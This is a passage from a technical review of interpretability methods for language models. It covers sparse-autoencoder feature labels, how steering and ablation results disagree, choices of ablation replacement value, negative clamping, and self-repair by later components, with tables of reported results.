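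One pair of these features nevertheless tracked the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over tokens. Ablating the pair lowered entropy, making the model more confident. The change was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the normalisation's scaling fixed, which suggests that the features affect entropy by changing the length of the residual stream vector, as the confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium do. Ablating other features in the same group had a negligible effect on entropy.

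If removal multiplies all logits by a factor k, then

logit change = (k − 1) × (the prompt's own logits)

The effect therefore points in the direction of whatever the model was already predicting. Suppose k = 1.25, "Paris" has a logit of 4 on one prompt, "seven" has a logit of 4 on another, and all other logits are zero. Removing the feature raises the logit of "Paris" from 4 to 5 on the first prompt and does the same for "seven" on the second. These two effects are perpendicular, but both make the model more confident.

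### Adding the same feature to many prompts

In experiments published in June 2026, Duan tested adding features rather than removing them, using features that weren't chosen for any task. Duan took 300 SAE features from each of four models and added each feature's direction at a strength of 1 to the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Each feature was strongly active in some passages and weak or inactive in others.

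The main measure was the average absolute cosine between the effect on each passage and the mean effect over all passages. These values are higher than C. If there are many effects of equal size, and all have a positive cosine with their mean, the average cosine with the mean is about √C, so 0.8 corresponds to C = 0.64 and 0.2 to C = 0.04.

Duan also tried to predict each feature's consistency from statistics that require no intervention, such as how close its decoder direction is to other features' directions, how many features are active alongside it, and how strongly the logit lens connects it to tokens. The last column of the table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured consistency.

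| Model | Layers after the edit | Cosine with the mean effect | Correlation of prediction with measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.80 to 0.88 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.17 to 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.21 to 0.22 | 0.36 |

Each cosine is an average over a group of 25 to 32 features, tested on new passages. At a cosine of 0.2, the mean effect accounts for only 4% of the squared length of an individual effect, compared with 64% at 0.8. A label based on the mean effect would therefore describe most of what a typical Pythia feature does to the logits, but very little of what a typical Gemma or Llama feature does.

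Consistency was much lower in the two models with many layers after the edit. This fits the earlier finding that a steering vector's effect varies more between tokens after passing through several layers. But the models also differ in size, training and type of SAE. Gemma and Llama have much larger vocabularies, so small changes to irrelevant tokens could lower their scores more. Four models aren't enough to separate these causes.

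Excessive strength is unlikely to explain why the effect depends on the prompt. In GPT-2 small, halving or doubling the strength left the cosine of the most consistent group at 0.60. The edits also barely changed the models' predicted probabilities. A strength of 1 may even be too low to move some features in Gemma and Llama off their activation plateaus.

Ignoring the sign also hides some disagreement. In GPT-2 small and Pythia, the scores were nearly the same with the sign included, so effects rarely opposed the mean. In Gemma, they fell to between 0.07 and 0.10. Duan used 256 new passages for Gemma, and 256 mutually perpendicular effects of equal size would score 0.06, because each one is part of the mean. The effects of these features were therefore only slightly more alike across passages than unrelated effects would be. Hoang and colleagues also found few shared directions when they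 studied the same layer of the same model with different SAEs and the opposite intervention.

Consistent features can be hard to identify in advance. Duan ranked features by a predicted score that favored high consistency and little disturbance of other features relative to the size of the effect. The group with the best predicted scores was more consistent than the group with the worst in GPT-2 small (0.61 against 0.54) and Pythia (0.88 against 0.80). In Llama, the two groups were almost the same (0.22 and 0.21). In Gemma, the group with the best predicted scores was less consistent (0.17 against 0.21), though this difference could easily be due to chance.

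The most useful statistic also varied between models, from the crowding of decoder directions in GPT-2 small to the length of the encoder's vector in Gemma. Predictions for Gemma were better when the target was the signed cosine, with a correlation of 0.40. But the method mostly found consistent features in models where features were already fairly consistent, and researchers working with larger models would still have to measure the effects.

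### Meanings that hold within one text

Some features seem to have one effect throughout a document and a different effect in the next. Sun and colleagues call them context-binding latents ("latent" is another word for an SAE feature). They come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. In one text, a feature from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B was active on facts about a casino, and its partner was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, the first was active on healthcare and the second on a press conference.

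To test whether these associations affect the output, Sun and colleagues gave the model at least 400 tokens of a text and collected the passages on which each feature of a pair had been active. They then let the model continue the text three times, once without steering and once steered towards each feature. To steer it, they removed the pair's current contribution and added one feature's direction at twice its earlier activation in that text. A second language model judged which feature's passages each continuation resembled more, or marked the continuation as unclear.

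Steering often changed the verdict in the intended direction. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes were in that direction, compared with about half expected by chance.

The researchers also had the continuations judged against passages from other texts where the same features were active. Across the 11 best-performing pairs, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. Some of this rise is expected because any continuation resembles its own text more than it resembles others. The changes in verdict are better evidence because both features' passages came from the same text and only the steering differed.

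If this account is right, such a feature works like a marker that the model attaches to a topic as it reads. Adding the feature's direction makes the model bring up whatever the marker stands for in that text. Sun and colleagues say they haven't proved this. The features could instead represent one general property that is hard to put into words and happens to distinguish casino facts from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

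### Whether a more abstract label restores stability

The features may have stable effects that their labels describe too concretely. The label "promotes 'apple'" is wrong on the next prompt, but "promotes the word that followed this sequence earlier" may be right every time. The cosine compares fixed tokens, so it can't detect this kind of regularity.

The reply works well for copying. The abstract label works as a rule that takes a prompt and returns a word, and anyone can apply it before running the experiment. It predicts that amplifying the feature will raise that word's logit and that ablating the feature will lower it, and either prediction could be false. The rule doesn't give the size of the change or the effect on the rest of the vocabulary. It also doesn't cover prompts with no repeated sequence, so it can't be used to predict what steering with the feature will do on most ordinary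 text.

A label such as "makes the model less confident" lets us predict that entropy will rise on any prompt, but not which words will be affected, because that depends entirely on what the model was about to predict. That may be enough for studying confidence, but it would be little use for controlling what the model writes about.

A researcher can use the label "promotes the topic that this feature has marked" to predict an effect only after looking at where the feature was active in the text, so the label is no help on a short prompt where the feature has not yet been active. Sun and colleagues had a language model label the casino feature without that information, from examples of text that activates it. The model produced specific descriptions when the examples came from a single text, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet, but when they came from several texts it produced descriptions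 such as "Referring to a specific action or event that is happening or has happened". That description fits almost any passage, so almost no test could show it to be wrong. These were input labels, but an output label can become uninformative in the same way.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) addresses a related problem in labelling steering effects. Its method uses a language model to label a feature's effect from steered text produced with several groups of prompts. The paper reports that early versions of this labeller tended to produce a separate effect for each group after seeing the text. The final instructions ask for the single most coherent effect across all groups and a score for how well each group shows it. The effect may be absent from some groups, and a feature with no sufficiently coherent effect can be placed in a category called "Indistinct". The search for a common label can therefore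 fail, whereas an unrestricted search for a more abstract description almost always finds one. The label is still based on the outputs it describes, so new prompts are needed to test how well it predicts the feature's effect.

Abstraction isn't always needed either. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found 114 features that each promote or suppress tokens with the same first letter. For one of them, 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Although "tokens beginning with R" is more general than any one token, it is only shorthand for a fixed list.

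A more abstract label can hold on fewer prompts than a concrete one. The steering vectors that Tan and colleagues tested had abstract labels, each naming a behaviour the vector was supposed to promote, and some of them failed to do so on almost half of the prompts. If such a vector mainly favoured the letter B, "promotes B" would have been more accurate on every prompt.

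## Why amplification and ablation can disagree

Even on a single kind of prompt, a feature can look important when researchers amplify it and irrelevant when they ablate it, or the other way round. Both results can be correct, because amplification tests whether more of the feature can produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the feature on those prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats steering as evidence that a feature is sufficient and ablation as evidence that it is necessary, but only under the conditions tested. A different feature might produce the same behaviour on other prompts, and adding a feature's direction may bypass the computation that normally produces the feature.

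### When either feature is enough, and when both are needed

Suppose a behaviour depends on two features with values a and b. Both are 1 on prompts that show the behaviour and 0 on prompts that don't. The later layers might compute the larger value, max(a, b), the smaller value, min(a, b), or the average:

| Intervention | a | b | max(a, b) | min(a, b) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, behaviour present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
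| Remove a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| None, behaviour absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With max, removing a changes nothing, but adding it when both features are 0 produces the whole behaviour. With min, removing a ends the behaviour, but adding it has no effect at any strength, since even min(10, 0) is 0. The two tests agree only for the average, where removing a halves the behaviour and adding it produces half.

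Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same two cases as OR and AND gates. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the OR case with two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so someone who removed one throw at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Mueller advises ablating a component where it is active and also injecting it where it is inactive.

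In 2024, Mueller knew of no large language model shown to have this kind of simultaneous redundancy, and expected that several causes of one effect would usually add up. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for all three arrangements (OR, AND and additive) in GPT-2 small, on tasks such as finishing a sentence with the right one of two names. They sorted the connections between the model's components by how the output changed when they put values from an altered prompt into a normal run, and when they did the reverse. Then they removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing one OR connection had little effect, removing one AND connection had about as much effect as removing two, and removing two additive connections had much more effect than removing one.

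That pattern is partly a result of the method, because the sorting relied on similar swaps. But Chen and colleagues also found that OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, as expected if they reflect redundancy, while AND connections typically came from components with different functions, as expected if they reflect joint dependence. Additive connections contributed the most to the output, so pure max and min cases are probably less typical than mixtures, at least among the attention heads and MLPs of this small model.

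### Installation, removal and rescue

Amplification and ablation also tend to differ in strength. Che and Li (2026) removed this difference in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* by using only values that the feature takes on real prompts.

Their tests use pairs of prompts. The target prompt c₁ shows more of some behaviour than the comparison prompt c₀, and the feature's natural values on the two are Z₁ and Z₀. Let Y(c, z) be the behaviour on prompt c when the experimenter sets the feature to z. The natural difference D is the average of Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀). Installation copies the target's value into the comparison prompt, and removal copies the comparison's value into the target prompt:

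installation ratio = average of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / D

removal ratio = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / D

A ratio of 1 means that swapping the feature's value accounts for the whole natural difference.

The third test, downstream rescue, begins with an edit to an earlier layer that changes both the feature and the behaviour on the target prompt. The experimenter then restores the feature to Z₁ while leaving the earlier edit in place. If Y_U is the behaviour after the earlier edit and Y_R the behaviour after the restoration, then

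rescue ratio = average of [Y_R − Y_U] / average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

In the max case, if the earlier edit sets both features to 0, the installation ratio is 1, the removal ratio is 0 and the rescue ratio is 1. In the min case, they are 0, 1 and 0. Removal therefore shows no effect when a feature has a duplicate, and rescue shows none when a feature needs the other one to work. Che and Li use the installation ratio to measure how far the feature suffices, and the larger of the removal and rescue ratios to measure how much the model uses it.

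### Strong steering and a small natural effect

Che and Li applied these tests to two SAE features that Ferrando and colleagues published in 2025. One is more active when Gemma 2 2B can recall facts about the film, song, city or basketball player in the prompt, and the other is more active when it can't. The second feature seemed to control whether the instruction-tuned model declines to answer.

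The published results replicated well. On 800 new entities, the features separated known from unknown ones with scores of 0.874 and 0.745, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Che and Li then repeated the published steering. They added the unknown-entity direction from the entity's last token to the end of the prompt, at a strength of 400, which is about twice the length of the residual stream vector. The model declined to answer 79.0% of questions, up from 33.0%, an increase of 46.0 percentage points (95% interval 40.5 to 51.5).

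In the next experiment, they edited only the entity's last token and set the feature to one of two values. The first, 15.5, was near the 95th percentile of the feature's natural values. The second, 117.8, was the value the published steering produces, which is more than three times the highest natural value on these questions (31.7).

| Feature value | Questions declined | Change from no edit |
|---|---|---|
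| No edit (median 4.8) | 37.0% | |
| 15.5 | 38.5% | +1.5 points (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8 | 49.0% | +12.0 points |

The higher value had an effect 10.5 points larger than the natural one (6.4 to 14.6). Che and Li suggest that such a large edit may act through the hidden pathways described earlier, which the feature's natural variation never engages. Their results are consistent with that, but an effect that simply grows with strength would produce similar results. Measured from the median, the larger edit was about ten times the size of the smaller one and had about eight times the effect, although the estimate for the smaller edit is too uncertain to confirm this explanation.

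The published steering also differed in the number of tokens it edited, as well as in size. The extreme value added 12 points when applied at the entity token alone, compared with 46 when the steering also covered the following tokens. The two experiments used different samples of questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the published effect comes from editing many tokens.

A test of the known-entity feature used pairs of names for the same thing, one common and one rare, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, using the common name instead of the rare one raised accuracy by 11.2 points (7.6 to 14.8). Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common-name prompt raised it by nearly as much, 10.6 points (7.2 to 14.0). Copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (−2.0 to 1.6). The information was present at that token,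 but this feature didn't carry it on its own.

Natural values had small effects for the entity features, but they can have large effects in other cases. When Che and Li set a direction for refusing instructions to its average value on prompts that cause refusal, refusals on 100 new prompts rose by 29 points (18 to 39).

### Opposite asymmetries

The full set of swaps covered three kinds of representation. The first was the pair of published features. The second was a "dense direction" in each of two models, calculated without an SAE as the difference between the average activations for unknown and known entities. The third was a set of 147 SAE features, at six points in Pythia-70M, that other researchers had linked to subject–verb agreement ("The nurse is", "The nurses are"). The table gives each ratio with its 95% interval.

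| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not run |
| Dense direction, Gemma | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Dense direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
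| Agreement set, Pythia-70M | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |

Adding or removing the two published features accounts for little of the natural difference, though the intervals, based on 148 pairs, are wide enough to include a third of it. Removal could have little effect because a duplicate feature still produces the behaviour, and we can't rule this out without a rescue test. A duplicate wouldn't explain why adding the features also has little effect, because a feature with a duplicate can still produce the behaviour by itself.

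Both numbers could be explained by the feature having a smaller role. If ten features each supplied a tenth of the behaviour, installing or removing any one of them would give a ratio of 0.1. Amplifying one of them to ten times its natural value could produce the entire behaviour, if the effect kept growing in proportion. The label "makes the model decline to answer" would then be true of the feature but greatly exaggerate its usual importance.

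The dense directions show the same two opposite asymmetries as the max and min cases, one in each model. In Llama, installing the unknown value raised the share of known-entity questions the model declined from 30% to 70%, while installing the known value lowered the share for unknown entities only from 75% to 72%. In Gemma, installing the unknown value raised the share for known entities only from 30% to 38%, but removing it lowered the share for unknown entities from 58% to 41%. Testing only by adding would therefore rank the Llama direction far above the Gemma one, while testing only by removing would reverse the ranking.

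The rescue results fit the min case for Gemma but not the max case for Llama. In Llama, the earlier edit lowered the share of declined questions by 12.5 points, and restoring the direction raised it by only 3.25 points. If the direction were a full substitute for whatever the edit had damaged, restoring it should have recovered nearly all 12.5 points, so redundancy can be at most part of the explanation.

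Scoring each response as either a refusal or an answer could also produce these asymmetries, because small changes inside the model may not affect the score until they cross a threshold. Suppose the two features in the earlier table add up, and the model declines when their total exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, either feature is enough, as with max, while a threshold of 1.5 requires both, as with min. The Llama and Gemma directions could then play similar roles in models with different thresholds. Measuring the probability of declining, instead of counting refusals, would help distinguish these explanations.

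Editing a feature at one token can miss part of its role if that role is spread over several tokens. Che and Li found that removing the refusal direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points (2 to 11), whereas removing it at every layer and position lowered them by 45 (35 to 55). Removal could also understate a direction's contribution if other components compensate for the loss, as the next section discusses.

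The agreement set scored highly on all three tests. On 232 pairs with nouns that weren't used to select the features, the swap accounted for about 95% of the natural difference in both directions. This shows that natural values can support claims about both sufficiency and use. But the set contains 147 features, which the earlier researchers had chosen for their effect on agreement, so the result provides little evidence about what any single feature does.

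### How the value gets written into the model

An instruction such as "set the feature to 15" can correspond to several different edits, because an SAE measures a feature's value with its encoder and writes it with its decoder, and the two don't match exactly. For the unknown-entity feature, adding one unit of the decoder direction raised the encoder's reading by only about 0.28. To reach the encoder reading they wanted, Che and Li had to add about 3.5 times as much of the direction as the usual clamping formula, h + (v − a)d, would. The small effects they found at natural values are therefore not due to the edit being too weak.

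Setting many features at once is harder, because changing one feature's value also changes the encoder's readings of others. For the agreement set, Che and Li compared two rules. The decoder rule adds each feature's decoder direction, multiplied by the requested change in its value, which leaves the encoder's readings slightly different from the requested values. The encoder rule searches for a change to the residual stream that makes the encoder's readings match all the requested values almost exactly.

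| Rule | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |
| Encoder | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) | 0.98 (0.94 to 1.02) | 0.56 (0.47 to 0.65) |

The encoder rule matched the requested values better than the decoder rule but reproduced the behaviour less well, except in removal, where the difference was within the margin of error. This is because later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output. Many different changes to the stream give the same 147 encoder readings but can affect the rest of the model differently. The average error in the gap between the two verbs' logits was 0.6 for the decoder rule and 1.5 for the encoder rule. Both rules made the model prefer the right verb on about 99% of pairs, so a score that only counted correct preferences would have hidden this difference.

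An output label that rests on installing a value therefore has to specify how the experimenter wrote it.

### The case for steering in both directions

*Many Are My Names*, an August 2026 study of the features behind a model's personas, argues that ablation is less informative than steering. An SAE often splits one concept across several features, so when one is removed, the others still carry it. The model can also recover the same information from another token, where different features represent it. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the study had linked to it. Steering adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies, so duplicates can't hide its effect.

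Steering with both signs can also show what a feature suppresses as well as what it promotes, according to the study. The main experiments used Gemma 3 4B and added plus or minus twice each feature's peak activation at every token, on 12 prompts with six outputs each. When the sign was negative, 11 of the features that made writing more vivid and literary unexpectedly caused the model to stop speaking as a character and sound like an assistant, for instance by commenting on how it would write the story. An ablation that left the text unchanged would not have revealed this effect.

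The argument about duplicates is correct, and the max case is an example of it. The preliminary check is weaker evidence. If steering linked a feature to its behaviour, a failed ablation could mean that duplicates still produced the behaviour, or that the model doesn't use the feature for it. Ablating all the suspected duplicates at once would help distinguish these explanations.

Strong steering can also produce effects that have little to do with features. *Many Are My Names* reports a control that put random directions of similar strength through the same procedure. Depending on the layer, 40% to 72% of them met the study's requirement for a consistent effect, so a consistent effect is poor evidence for a feature's label. However, most of these effects were not coherent across different kinds of prompt, and none of the random directions made the model sound like an assistant. The link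 between literary style and the assistant's voice is therefore unlikely to be an accident of strong steering.

An experiment with weaker steering, at a quarter and half of the selected features' average peak activation, supports that link. Positive steering with these literary features moved the model's internal state towards the one it has when playing a character, and negative steering moved it towards the assistant's state. At the great majority of later layers, the shifts were larger than random directions at similar angles would explain. These shifts are in the model's internal state rather than its text, but they make it less likely that the contrast exists only at extreme strengths.

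Che and Li and the persona study don't refute each other. The persona study gives good reasons not to treat a failed ablation as proof that a feature has no role. Che and Li show that a successful steering experiment doesn't reveal how large that role is at the feature's ordinary values. Setting the feature to values it takes naturally avoids the main weaknesses of ablation and steering, because duplicates can't mask the result and the feature stays in its usual range. This method still fails when the feature has an effect only in combination with another, so a complete account also needs ablation.

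### What to put in the feature's place

Ablation requires a replacement value. Besides zero and the feature's average, researchers use its value on another input, which is called resample ablation. The choice matters more for some features than for others. Suppose one feature has a value of 8 on one token in a hundred and 0 elsewhere, while a second is always active, with values between 5 and 7 and an average of 6. The table gives the resulting change in the amount of the feature's direction:

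| Ablation | First feature, at a value of 8 | First feature, at a value of 0 | Second feature, at a value of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −8 | 0 | −7 |
| Mean | −7.92 | +0.08 | −1 |
| Resample | −8 in 99 cases of 100, otherwise 0 | 0 in 99 cases of 100, otherwise +8 | between −2 and 0 |

All three usually amount to the same edit for the sparse feature where it is active, but zero ablation is by far the largest edit for the constantly active one. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, explains that zero ablation removes both the average and the part that varies with the input, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. A feature whose steady presence matters can therefore look essential under zero ablation but unimportant under mean ablation.

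Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation because zero has no special meaning for most parts of a model. Mueller makes an exception for SAE features because their default value is zero. Mueller's reasoning suits sparse features better than dense ones.

A drawback of mean ablation for sparse features is that it adds a small amount of the feature's direction at tokens where the feature is inactive. Guo and colleagues found that this shifts the model's score at the last token even when the feature was never active there. Zero ablation doesn't change inactive tokens, but in 213 of the 548 cases where it had a noticeable effect, the feature was never active at the last token, so the effect must have come from earlier in the prompt.

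The value that replaces an ablated component can also do damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information about the input, from spoofing, which inserts false or contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant that least damages the model's predictions. On a task where GPT-2 small chooses between two names, replacing a typical attention head or MLP with this constant did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Most of the damage measured by the standard methods therefore came from the replacement value, not from the loss of information.

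Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image-recognition networks, setting units to their averages did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. The choice can also make little difference. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated whole groups of heads and MLPs in five language models and found that the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. But accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, so it is a less sensitive measure than the one Li and Janson used.

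*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that some researchers prefer resampling because zeros and averages may take the model too far from activations that can really occur. What a resampling test can find depends on the source of the replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping values between a prompt about the country that Angela Merkel leads and one about the country that Joe Biden leads. A feature that identifies the person will differ between the two prompts, so the swap can reveal its role. The swap won't change a feature that indicates that the answer should be a country, because it is the same in both prompts, but zero ablation could show that the output depends on it. Che and Li's removal test is also a matched swap, so a low removal ratio means only that the feature doesn't account for the difference between the paired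 prompts.

### Negative steering is not ablation

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes ablating a feature, which means multiplying it by 0, from negating it, which means multiplying it by a negative number. Negation gives the feature a value it can't have naturally, though researchers sometimes describe this as removing the feature.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, show how much this can matter. They studied a feature in Gemma 2B that is active on text about evolution and natural selection, with values up to about 11 on their biology questions. On one multiple-choice question, the model gave the correct answer, A, a probability above 0.99. The researchers then clamped the feature to lower and lower values wherever it was active:

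| Clamped value | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 (ablation) | No noticeable change, A still above 0.99 |
| −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely |
| −18 to −20 | C above 0.99 |

Ablating the feature reveals no visible role in this answer, but clamping it to a negative value seems to control the answer. Negative clamping also made the model confident in a wrong answer, C, whereas losing a fact should normally make it uncertain. Farrell and colleagues conclude that negative values are necessary to make the model fail such questions. That may be all that matters to someone who wants to block an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer normally depends on the feature.

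Pushing a feature below zero may also add something to the residual stream. With paired features such as the context-binding ones, pushing one member below zero moves the residual stream towards the other. The assistant-like behaviour in the persona study could have a similar origin, because subtracting twice a literary feature's peak activation left it, at the token where it peaked, as far below zero as it had been above. Ablating the same features on prompts for stories and characters would show whether their normal activity suppresses the assistant-like behaviour, or whether the behaviour appears only when they are pushed below zero.

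Suppressing an answer is weak evidence for a feature's label. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes multiplying features by −2 as ablation. This moves a feature with a value of 4 to −8, a change three times as large as true ablation, which would set it to 0. Random sets of features suppressed the model's original answer about as often as sets chosen by their labels. The labelled sets did better when the experiment also amplified features to produce a particular new answer. In tests on products, they succeeded in 41.7% of cases, and the random sets in at most 7.6%.

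## What other components do when a feature is removed

When an experimenter ablates a feature, later layers may change what they add to the residual stream. If these changes make up for part of the loss, the model's output changes less, and the ablation understates the feature's direct contribution. Researchers call this self-repair and have studied it mainly in attention heads and neurons, but ablating an SAE feature could trigger it too, because later layers read the same residual stream.

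### Direct contribution and measured effect

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair on the logit of the correct next token:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

A component's direct effect is the amount it adds to the logit through the direct path, with the final normalisation held at its usual scale. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Someone who relied on the ablation alone would estimate the head's contribution at 0.2, less than half its direct effect.

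In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating a layer usually did less damage than its direct effect implied, even though the ablation also deprives later layers of an input, which should add to the damage. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. These responses were strongest at middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

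Rushing and Nanda then ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

Two mechanisms help offset the removal of an attention head. The first is the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the normalisation scales up every remaining contribution. By one rough estimate, this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. The second is "anti-erasure". If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron reads the head's output and adds −0.7x, removing the head also removes the neuron's −0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

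A few neurons often accounted for much of the anti-erasure on a given prompt, but the set of neurons varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### Constant opposition or a dormant backup

Anti-erasure doesn't require any component to do anything new. The other possibility is that a backup component, which normally contributes little, contributes more when another component is removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) interpret a well-known case in GPT-2 small this way in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it has to supply "Mary". Three attention heads contribute strongly to this answer, but removing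 all three lowers the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight other heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight heads at their normal outputs after the removal lowers the gap by a further 0.57, so their response helps preserve the answer.

A single ablation can't distinguish constant opposition from a backup that switches on. Suppose a feature with value a adds a to a logit, and its normal value is 1. In one model, a later unit always adds −0.7a. In another, a backup adds nothing until a falls below 0.5, and then adds 1.4 × (0.5 − a). The table gives the total contribution to the logit:

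| Feature value | With constant opposition | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

Removing the feature lowers the logit by 0.30 in both models, so telling them apart requires testing intermediate values. Halving the feature lowers the logit by 0.15 in the model with constant opposition and by 0.50 in the model with a backup. Under constant opposition, the feature's net effect is 0.3 per unit at every value. In the model with a backup, its effect is 1 per unit near its normal value, which an output label based on ablation would greatly understate.

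### One scale for every intervention

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu ran such a test in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured what they call the verdict margin, the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens.

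In each model, they found one or two neurons that strongly supported the right verdict, which they call the core. Setting the core to its values on the partner prompts removed 53% to 57% of the margin. They then placed every possible value of a core neuron on one scale. If its normal value on the prompt is a, and m is the midpoint between its values on the two paired prompts, replacing a with v gives a dose of

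λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value. At 0 it is at the midpoint, where it carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading. At −1 it has the value from the opposite prompt, and below −1 it moves past that value.

The next step was to measure what a later unit contributes at each dose. Ahmad and colleagues set the core to λ on both prompts of a pair, each relative to its own normal value. They then replaced the later unit's activation on one prompt with its activation on the other and recorded how far the verdict margin fell. The fall is the unit's contribution, E. It is positive if the unit supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. They fitted a straight line to the contributions at λ = +1, 0 and −1:

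E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the unit contributes using information that reaches it by other routes, and γλ is what it contributes in response to the core. A unit with a negative γ opposes the core's signal, and one with a positive γ relays it. Ablating the core also removes what relaying units add in response to it, so they make the measured damage larger than the core's direct effect, whereas opposing units make it smaller.

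Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose the later units, selecting those whose output directions promoted or suppressed words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the core and 16 relayed it.

### A neuron in Gemma

One of the opposing units is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B whose output direction promotes "wrong". Adding its contributions on the true and false prompts gives the line E(λ) = −0.44 − 1.45λ:

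| λ | Measured contribution | Contribution on the line |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| 0 | | −0.4 |
| −1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| −3 | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| −5 | +3.8 | +6.8 |
| −7 | +3.9 | +9.7 |

In the normal model, this neuron lowers the right answer's margin. According to the line, 1.45 of that reduction is a response to the core and 0.44 comes from other sources. Moving the core to the midpoint removes the first part. This looks like repair because the neuron now lowers the margin by much less, but it still doesn't raise it.

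It starts to do so only when λ falls below about −0.3. By then the core favours the wrong answer, so a neuron that opposes it favours the right one. Of the total rise from −2.1 to +3.9, only the part up to +1.1 occurs while the core stays between its values on the two prompts. Beyond that the response saturates, and by −7 the line overestimates the contribution by a factor of about 2.5.

The neuron's output direction does not change. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether its contribution changes because its activation changes or because later components process its output differently. If only the activation changes, the label "promotes 'wrong'" could be correct at every dose, while "opposes the right answer" would be correct only at some.

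### Evidence that the opposition is already there

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these units respond to the core all the time, and that removing the core's signal only reveals this response rather than recruiting the units. If the units instead switched on at some threshold, their contributions should stay flat until that threshold and then change.

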